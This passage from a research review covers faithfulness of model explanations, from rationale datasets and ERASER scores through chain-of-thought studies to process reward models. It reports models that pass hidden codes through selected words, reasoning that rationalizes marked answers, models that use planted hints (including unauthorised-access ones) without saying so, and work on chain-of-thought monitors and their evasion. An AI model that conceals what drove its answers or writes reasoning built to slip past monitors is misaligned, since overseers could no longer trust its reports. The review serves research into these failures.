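| Evidence Inference | Judge what a clinical trial found | 9,900 | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia | 10,700 | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 |
| FEVER | Check a claim against a source | 110,200 | 327 |
| MultiRC | Judge answers to questions about a passage | 32,100 | 303 |
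| CoS-E | Commonsense questions | 10,900 | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 568,900 | 16 |

Zaidan and colleagues highlighted the film reviews in 2007, marking 7% to 9% of the words. DeYoung and colleagues later hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the reviews, and their highlights covered 19% of the words. A model that highlights every relevant phrase would therefore look wrong if it were judged by the old highlights instead of the new ones.

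ERASER measures how well a model's highlights match the human ones, and it also has two scores for faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

If the model relied on the highlighted words, deleting them should lower its confidence, which gives a high comprehensiveness score. Keeping only those words should barely change its confidence, which gives a low sufficiency score because sufficiency measures the drop in confidence.

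For example, a logistic classifier might have weights of 0.4 for "wonderful", 2.2 for "Pixar" and 0 for "film". The review "wonderful Pixar film" then totals 2.6, which gives a probability of 0.93 that it is positive. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" scores badly on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Removing that word lowers the probability to 0.90, so comprehensiveness is 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03. Keeping only that word lowers it to 0.60, so sufficiency is 0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33. Highlighting "Pixar" instead gives a comprehensiveness of 0.33 and a sufficiency of 0.03, which are both good.

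A person asked to justify the label would highlight "wonderful". The first explanation matches that highlight exactly but misdescribes the classifier. The second describes the classifier well, even though it has no overlap with the highlight. Agreement with human highlights therefore measures plausibility. It would also measure faithfulness only if the model used the same words as people, and researchers are usually trying to find out whether it does.

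The two measures also diverged in DeYoung and colleagues' own results. They ranked the words in film reviews by attention and by LIME, using the same classifier. Attention matched the human highlights better, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for a random ranking (1 would be a perfect match). But deleting LIME's top-ranked words lowered the classifier's confidence more, by an average of 0.187 compared with 0.129 for attention's.

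DeYoung and colleagues regard their two faithfulness scores as a starting point, and both scores have weaknesses. A text with words missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training, which alone can change the model's confidence. Also, if "great" appears twice and an explanation highlights only one instance, deleting that instance may not change the model's confidence, even though the word was the model's reason.

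### Selecting words and predicting from them alone

A more drastic approach is to build the model so that it can use only the highlighted words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and picks some words, and a predictor sees only those. If zₜ is 1 when the selector picks word t and 0 otherwise, training minimises the average of

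(prediction from the selected words − correct rating)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The second term penalizes every selected word. The third penalizes every switch between selecting and skipping, which favours phrases over scattered words. Because each word is either selected or not, training cannot adjust a selection gradually, so it samples several selections and makes those with lower loss more likely.

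The method needs no human highlights. Lei and colleagues trained it on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. When predicting the appearance rating, the selector chose 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a network with attention. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, reports that the method performed about as well as using the full text.

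In some models, a selector picks words from the text and a predictor uses only those words. DeYoung and colleagues call these models "inherently faithful" because we know which words the predictor used. This is true of the predictor, but the selector has read the whole text and can pass on its own prediction through the words it picks.

Suppose one review is "The plot drags, and the acting is dull." and another is "The plot races, and the acting is superb." The selector classifies the first as negative and picks the comma, and classifies the second as positive and picks the full stop. The predictor soon learns which symbol goes with which label, so it is always right. The penalties are tiny because each selection contains a single symbol. But the highlighted comma doesn't show a reader why the first review is negative, because it omits "drags" and "dull", the words the selector based its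 decision on.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced the punctuation code in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and also found something like it in practice. They gave the selector an extra input, the label that another network had predicted from the full text. On reviews of a beer's appearance, this raised accuracy from 81.4% to 87.0%, almost the same as with the full text. But one of the selector's explanations for a negative review consisted of ". looks", "no" and "no", although the review compared the beer to swamp water.

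To measure the problem, Yu and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the label from the words that the selector had left out. It reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with only 83.1% using the words left out by a random selection, so the selector had removed less of the evidence than random selection did.

To fix this, they trained the selector against the extra network, rewarding selections that left it little evidence. The extra network's accuracy fell to 73.6%, while the main predictor's fell only slightly, to 85.3%. Guessing would get about 50%, so a good deal of evidence remained outside the selections, though these were limited to about eight words each.

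Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) produced an extreme case with images in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They used an existing method called L2X to train a selector and a predictor on handwritten digits, and allowed the selector to reveal just one pixel. The pair classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel's value contains too little information about the digit to explain that accuracy, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position by reserving one of the 784 positions for each of the ten digits.

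They exposed the code with an independent evaluator, a network trained on images with randomly hidden pixels. Because the pixels were hidden at random, the evaluator could learn what the visible ones reveal about the digit but not the selector's code. Given L2X's selections, it got 11.4% right, about the same as guessing. Training a new network on the selections would not have revealed this, because that network could have learned the code too.

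Jethani and colleagues also proved that this training can favour leaving out features that determine which other features matter. For example, if a patient has chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the more informative image, then reveal only that image and leave troponin out of the explanation.

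They solved this by training the predictor on random selections too, so that it and the selector could not develop a shared code. On the digits, the method reached 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. Two radiologists who compared explanations of chest X-rays also ranked the method well ahead of three others that train the selector and predictor together.

### The same leak in free text

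The wording of written explanations can also reveal the label. In e-SNLI, explanations of neutral pairs often contain "does not imply", and explanations of contradictions often contain "cannot". Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time.

They saw this as useful. In one of their models, a first network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from it, which they thought made it more likely that a correct label had the right reasons behind it. There was some support for this, since a network that saw only the hypothesis guessed 66 of 100 labels correctly but produced fewer than seven correct explanations. Correct explanations are therefore much harder to produce by exploiting quirks of the data than correct labels are. But an explanation doesn't have to be correct to convey a label. The first network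 could choose "contradiction" for a bad reason and write any sentence containing "cannot", and the second could predict the label from that word, much as the predictor does from the comma.

Comparing a model's explanations with human ones doesn't show whether they are correct. Camburu and colleagues made this comparison using BLEU, which measures shared phrasing. One of their models scored 22.40 against the human explanations, almost the same as the 22.51 that humans scored against each other. But when the researchers read its explanations for sentence pairs it had labelled correctly, they judged only 35% to be correct. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers who use e-SNLI therefore tend to check 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

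Hase and colleagues instead asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will answer. Their observer was a language model, T5. For each item, it guesses the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it is right from the explanation alone, the explanation "leaks". The researchers split the items into leaking and non-leaking groups and calculate, within each group,

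accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone.

The leakage-adjusted score is the unweighted average of the two results, so the larger group counts no more than the smaller one. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. In that group, the explanations raise the observer's correct guesses from 63 to 90, a gain of 30 percentage points. In the other ten, correct guesses fall from seven to six, a loss of 10 points. The adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points. Without the adjustment, it would be 26 points.

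By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak, which Hase and colleagues don't consider a fault in itself. The adjusted score for human explanations was 14.7 points on CoS-E and 4.3 on e-SNLI. One model that wrote its explanations without seeing its own answer scored −15.8 on e-SNLI, because the explanations that didn't leak misled the observer. Its explanations would have looked excellent if judged only by the observer's overall accuracy, which was still 93.7%.

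Crowd workers also rated the explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. The adjusted score had no clear relationship with the ratings. This is another reason to distrust human approval as a measure of faithfulness. But the adjusted score is also only a rough measure. When three of the researchers replaced T5 as the observer for 600 items, their item-level results correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29).

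Hase and colleagues then trained models to write explanations that help the observer without leaking. This reduced leaking from 86% to 75% in one case, but the adjusted score changed by a statistically significant amount for only one of the four models.

### Whether the explanations made models better

Training on explanations often makes a model's explanations more like human ones, but it is much less clear that it improves the answers. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei's model with and without human highlights. On e-SNLI, the highlights raised the overlap between the model's selections and the human ones from 0.38 to 0.69, and the label-prediction score from 0.903 to 0.917. On MultiRC, the overlap rose from 0 to 0.46, but the prediction score rose only from 0.648 to 0.655. On film reviews, both fell slightly. The gains in overlap fit Strout and colleagues' finding that people prefer the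 sentences chosen by a network trained on highlights.

Free-text explanations have produced similar results. Camburu and colleagues found that their model reached 83.96% accuracy on SNLI when it also learned to write explanations and 84.01% when it didn't. They also tested whether learning to explain made the model more robust by running it on two other inference datasets without further training. Accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs.

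Rajani and colleagues reported better results. Human explanations in the training data raised their classifier's accuracy on commonsense questions from 63.8% to 65.5%. Accuracy reached 72.6% when the classifier was instead given explanations written by another language model, trained on CoS-E, in both training and testing. With human explanations at test time it was 89.8%, though Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The people who wrote the explanations already knew the answers, and the classifier still scored 84.5% when it saw the explanations without the question.

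Hase and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with T5 in both roles and found no significant change in accuracy. Part of Rajani's gain may therefore have come from the knowledge of the second language model, GPT, rather than from the human reasons it had learned to imitate.

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal studied when explanations help models. On an artificial task designed so that explanations supplied information the model lacked, a model that could look up relevant explanations scored above 95%, while models without them stayed below 65%. On three real datasets, including e-SNLI, looking up explanations did not improve results, possibly because a pretrained model already contains, or can infer, most of the information in them.

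Samuel Carton and colleagues had more success in *What to Learn, and How* (2021), gaining about three percentage points on MultiRC. They found that training a model to match human highlights as closely as possible is not the best way to improve its answers, and that some highlights contain more useful information than others. Their gain came from training methods that account for these findings. Results on robustness are also mixed. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), Howard Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the inputs of models that select words before predicting. The models could sometimes ignore the added text, but training them on human highlights did not reliably help.

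### Explanation data in 2025 and 2026

Much of the explanatory text used to train language models now comes from other models instead of crowd workers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1, most of which contained written reasoning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Human annotations are still useful when someone has to specify which evidence matters, as with the boxes that Gong and colleagues used to train vision-language models in 2026.

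Researchers also use the older datasets to test language models. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, Noah Siegel and colleagues (2025) inserted words into examples from e-SNLI and similar collections, then checked whether a model's explanation mentioned the inserted words that affected its answer. The test doesn't require explanations to resemble the ones that crowd workers wrote. Larger and more capable models did better on it.

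## From explaining an answer to reasoning towards it

The crowd workers behind e-SNLI and CoS-E explained answers they already knew. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers increasingly had language models write out steps to find an answer, as a student does in algebra. Camburu's two-stage model had already put the explanation before the label, but it learned from explanations by people who had seen the label. When the text comes first, the model processes it before answering, so the text can help compute the answer, but it can also just justify an answer the model would have given anyway.

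### Written solutions and scratchpads

*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced AQuA, a set of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions. About a third came from exam practice questions, and crowd workers wrote the rest by adapting those. One problem is to find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack are both kings. The solution divides the number of pairs of kings, 6, by the number of pairs of cards, 1,326, to get 1/221.

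Ling and colleagues' network wrote its solution word by word. At any point it could run one of 22 operations, such as dividing two numbers, and put the result in the text or in a hidden memory. It chose an option only after finishing the solution, so the researchers considered the text more faithful than explanations composed afterwards. The network got 36.4% of the test problems right, mostly ones that take one or two operations. Standard networks got about 20%, no better than guessing among five options.

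*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token, so it cannot spend longer on a harder sum. Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Because the carry is in the text, the model can read it when it adds the next column.

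Large enough models learned to add numbers of up to eight digits this way and could solve some sums with nine- or ten-digit numbers. Models trained without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums. The scratchpad also raised accuracy in evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. However, when models had only 374 real Python programs to learn from, one that wrote out each step of a program's execution predicted the result correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 10% for one that predicted it directly. A scratchpad also has no built-in check that each step follows from the one before, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

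### Chain-of-thought prompting

Training on scratchpads requires many worked solutions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large enough model needs only a few, placed in the prompt before the question. Eight examples were enough for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

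Small models gained much less. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, solved 3.0% of the GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 3.1% when it reasoned first. On commonsense questions, reasoning first raised its accuracy from 20.9% to 36.6%, still far below the 60.0% it reached after ordinary training on the answers.

### STaR

Those GPT-J figures come from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, who wanted a model to learn from its own reasoning. Their method needs a large set of questions with answers, but only about ten examples of written reasoning. It works as a loop:

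1. The model sees the examples and a training question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. If the answer is correct, the program keeps the reasoning.
3. If the answer is wrong, the program asks again with the correct answer marked, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this "rationalization".
4. The program removes the mark from these examples, as if the model had found the reasoning without help.
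5. It trains a fresh copy of the original model on everything it has kept, and the new model starts again at step 1.

The loop ends when accuracy stops improving. Without step 3, the model would learn nothing from questions it cannot yet answer.

On the commonsense questions, GPT-J reached 68.8% without the rationalization stage and 72.5% with it, about the same as a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly (73.0%). On GSM8K, the loop raised accuracy from 5.8% to 10.1%, and rationalization added only 0.6 points.

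Zelikman and colleagues describe the loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning, in which training makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

where yᵢ is the correct answer to question i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer after it has written some reasoning, and the term in brackets is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The quality of the reasoning does not appear in the formula. With five options, a model that guesses is right about 20% of the time, and the program then keeps whatever reasoning came with the guess. When the researchers made the model's sampling more random in order to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came with bad reasoning, and the trained models got worse.

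Rationalization has a similar weakness. One question asks where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the dataset's answer is "train station". In a variant that kept some marked answers in the training data, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport and that the answer was therefore "train station". It had learned that the marked answer is always right, even when its reasoning supports a different one.

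Later variants of STaR also learn from the failed attempts that the original discards, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Developers now train "reasoning models", such as DeepSeek's R1, to reason at length before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training usually rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through the reasoning's contribution to that answer.

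### Computation and justification

In step 1 of STaR, the model writes to find an answer, and in step 3 it writes to defend one. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Scott Emmons and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for chains of thought in general. Text serves as computation if the model needs it to reach the answer, and as justification if the model could have reached the answer without it.

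The same words can justify an answer a model already has or help compute it, and a reader who sees only the text cannot tell which. When Claude said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it was justifying an answer it already had, and Anthropic's tracing found a different calculation. Nye's models also wrote down a carried 1, but they did so before the answer, as part of the computation, and models that could not write it failed on long sums.

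Korbak and colleagues explain why some tasks require a written chain of thought. Within a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text or that it contains all the relevant reasoning.

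### Hints that models used without saying so

Many questions do not require a long series of steps, and for those the model's written reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by reordering the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

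The experiment shows that an influence on the answer was missing from the text, but not that the models ignored their own reasoning. The pattern may have led a model to write an argument for option B, and that argument may then have led it to answer B.

Reasoning models mention such influences more often than ordinary models do, though still in a minority of cases. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, marked the correct options in a few easy examples with a black square, then put a square beside a possibly wrong option in the real question. When the square changed the answer, the best ordinary model mentioned its influence 3% of the time, compared with 17%, 25% and 35% for three reasoning models.

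Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025 with several kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity was not the reason for the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some reasoning models have written "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

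Chen and colleagues also tried to get Claude to mention hints more often by training it on hard maths and coding problems, rewarding only correct answers. The rate rose, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers over 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

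A hint test can only detect when a model leaves out something the researchers planted. The questions in this test were also easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a model didn't need to work through the hint in writing.

### Cutting and altering the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and interfered with the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. This resembles ERASER's deletion scores, except that it removes the model's own words instead of words in the input. *LIFT* (2025), which uses the same test, scores step i of a chain r₁, …, rₙ as

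log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where q is the question and a the answer. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the whole chain but only 0.3 when the chain stops before step i, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the score is zero and the remaining steps made no difference.

The reasoning affected the model's answers much more on some tasks than on others. On Ling's algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model already got 96% of the easiest set right without reasoning. Reasoning that often changed the answer did not always improve accuracy much. On a set of logic questions, it changed answers more often than on any other task except algebra, but accuracy rose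 by only one percentage point.

In the second test, another model inserted a mistake into the reasoning and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It was evidently using the written reasoning. Across the eight tasks, the results largely agreed with those of the first test.

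Two more tests checked whether the model was using the text in a hidden way. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so the benefit did not come merely from extra processing time. Having a model reword the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the benefit did not come from a code in the phrasing either, such as the comma and full stop that could signal the label to Lei's predictor.

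Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could more often reach its answer without it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that all of these models came from one proprietary family.

If the model gives the same answer after its reasoning text is cut short, it didn't need the rest of the text. The text could still be accurate, because the model may have gone through the same steps internally. If the answer changes, the text affected it, but the text may still leave out another influence, such as the position of the correct option. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's real reasoning, and they present each test as ruling out one kind of failure, not as proof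 of faithfulness.

### Passing remarks

The hints in these experiments were artificial. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, studied the kind of detail that appears in ordinary requests. For example, a user choosing between two flights might mention that one airline has been criticised for how it treats its staff. Each request had an "implicit" version, which mentions the detail in passing, and an "explicit" version, which tells the model to act on the detail and conceal having done so. Another model, based on GPT-5, then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the first model. The researchers told this second model which detail to look for, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

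Across seven reasoning models, the passing remarks changed between 31% and 53% of everyday choices. The reader model detected the influence in 16% of those cases. When the user had asked for concealment, it detected the influence in 62% of cases, because the models tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning. Researchers who test models by telling them to hide something may therefore overestimate how much a trace reveals.

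The gap depended on the task. On hard exam questions with a version of Turpin's position pattern, the reader detected the influence in about 5% of changed answers for six of the models and in 75% for the seventh, Grok 3 Mini. But when a remark affected which software library a model chose for a programming task, the reader detected its influence 93% of the time, about as often as in the explicit version.

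When the researchers told the models to base everyday choices on practical factors such as price and convenience, detection fell from 16% to 5%, but the remarks still changed almost as many choices. The instruction removed the remark from the reasoning without removing its influence, much as Pruthi's penalty removed gender words from the attention map.

These figures depend on the reader, which agreed with human judges in 88% of the cases they checked. A better reader might find more. For the three Claude models, the reader had only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic does not release the full text.

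### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude from such results that a chain of thought does not by itself explain how a model reached its answer. They say a faithful chain must be sound, affect the answer, and include all the relevant causes. The hint experiments show chains failing the last requirement. For unsound chains, Barez and colleagues cite work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who planted no hints. In one kind of case, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so some of the calculation must have happened outside them.

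They worry that in practice people trust chains of thought too readily. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that leaving something out is different from misdescribing it. Any short text has to omit most of what happens in a large network. They repeated the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the chains failed it. But many of those chains passed other tests. In some settings, replacing the chain with three dots changed up to 60% of the answers.

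They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let x be the question without the hint, c the reasoning the model writes for it, and c_h the reasoning it writes when the hint is present but goes unmentioned. If p(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect is the average of

p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose that, with no hint in the prompt, the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.1 after its ordinary reasoning and 0.4 after the reasoning it wrote under the hint. The text alone has then raised the probability by 0.3. With the professor's hint, this effect was significantly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions.

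That is good evidence that the text contributed to the answer. It is less reassuring for someone who has to judge the model by reading the text, because a chain that passes on the professor's influence without mentioning the professor looks like an ordinary argument about the question.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main result has a similar limitation. They sampled many chains for each question and found that one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 chains about 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than deceptive, but a user normally sees only one. For less conspicuous hints, sampling more chains from the small models hardly increased the chance of a mention. The program that checked for mentions was also unreliable, though the other tests' results held up when the researchers kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

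The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain can leave things out and still give enough insight for a particular purpose, and want to keep using chains of thought alongside other checks. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, considers one such purpose in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It asks whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggest that it might. METR recommends treating the text as a tool the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as an account of the model's thinking.

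### Tasks that require the reasoning

If a model uses its written reasoning as a tool, that reasoning should reveal most when the model cannot do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues tested this by making hints harder to use. Duzan and Cooper Stickland report that when a model had to do several steps of arithmetic to act on a hint, cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it disappeared.

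The result has held up on other models. Dhoot's *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. With simple hints, every model silently gave the hinted answer more often than it would have without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required computation, the largest increase was 5 points.

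Duzan and Cooper Stickland found a weaker effect with their passing remarks. They split the fact about the airline into links scattered through the prompt: one company operates the airline under licence, that company pays a second one to do its ground handling, and the second company was fined for withholding overtime pay. A model had to connect these links before the fact could affect its choice. For remarks that they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5 but barely changed for Grok 3 Mini. About half of the influences still went undetected. A model may have to trace the links in writing, but it can still leave out that they decided its choice.

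How much reasoning a model has to write down also depends on the model. Six links were enough to make most of the seven models reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. If later models can do even more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

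## Rewarding the steps of a solution

STaR keeps any reasoning that ends in the right answer, even if the model guessed or made two mistakes that cancelled out. One remedy is to grade the reasoning too. Researchers have mostly tried this in mathematics, where solutions divide fairly naturally into steps and a competent person can tell whether a step is right. They usually use a process reward model (PRM), a language model that scores each step of a solution. The main alternative is an outcome reward model (ORM), which scores the solution as a whole and is trained only on whether final answers were correct.

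### Building a process reward model

A language model, the generator, first writes many solutions to each training problem, with every step on its own line. People read the solutions and mark each step right or wrong. They usually stop at the first mistake, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a wrong number. A second language model then learns to predict the labels. After each step i it gives a probability pᵢ that the step is correct, and training minimises

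−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 if the person marked the step as correct and 0 if not.

Comparing whole solutions requires a single number for each, usually the product or the minimum of its step scores. If the three steps of a solution score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40, the product is 0.37 and the minimum is 0.40. The product can be read as the probability that every step is correct, but it penalizes long solutions. A solution with ten steps that each score 0.90 has a product of 0.35, slightly below the three-step solution's 0.37, even though its minimum is 0.90 rather than 0.40.

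Developers can use the scores to choose among solutions or to train the generator. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N solutions to a new problem and the program picks the one with the highest score, which leaves the generator unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as the reward for training the generator.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. Working at DeepMind, they used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They counted wrong final answers separately from reasoning errors, which they defined as mistakes in the steps of solutions that reach the right answer. Reasoning errors are harder to filter out, because a program can easily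 check a final answer but not the reasoning behind it.

One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

To train their PRM, the researchers had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. They compared several combinations of training and selection, with 96 solutions to choose from for each problem:

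| Training of the generator | Selection of the solution | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitate human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitate human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward a high ORM score | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

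Rewarding a model for right answers, which is essentially what STaR does, produced almost as many right answers as training it to imitate human solutions. But the reasoning behind those answers was faulty nearly twice as often, which no one would have noticed by checking only the answers.

The ORM reduced reasoning errors almost as much as the PRM did, even though it was trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer and checking it. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

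The figures for reasoning errors are rough. Readers checked 200 solutions per system, and the PRM's error rate of 3.5% becomes 0.5% if both readers have to agree on a mistake and 6.5% if one is enough. The small gap between the PRM and the ORM is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### 800,000 step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, and a harder set of competition problems, MATH. Its dataset, PRM800K, also had far more labels, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, using "neutral" for steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading.

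Random solutions would have wasted much of the labellers' time on obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly showed them solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the latest version of the process reward model (PRM) rated highly. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

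For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The PRM's top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, or 77.6% when solutions were scored by their minimum step score instead of the product. The PRM beat both the ORM and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM got 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The generator correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° to −√3 in only about one in a thousand attempts, but the PRM still picked out a correct solution.

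The PRM could still miss a mistake that sounded reasonable. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The generator's solution counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either, so ten of the 30 possible exchanges leave the bags with the same contents. The PRM accepted the faulty step and the resulting answer of 1/6, when the correct answer is 1/3.

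The main comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was ten times larger, while the PRM's consisted mostly of cases selected for difficulty. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, with the large PRM replacing the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label: the large PRM's label for each step, its label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best, and those trained on final-answer checks performed worst.

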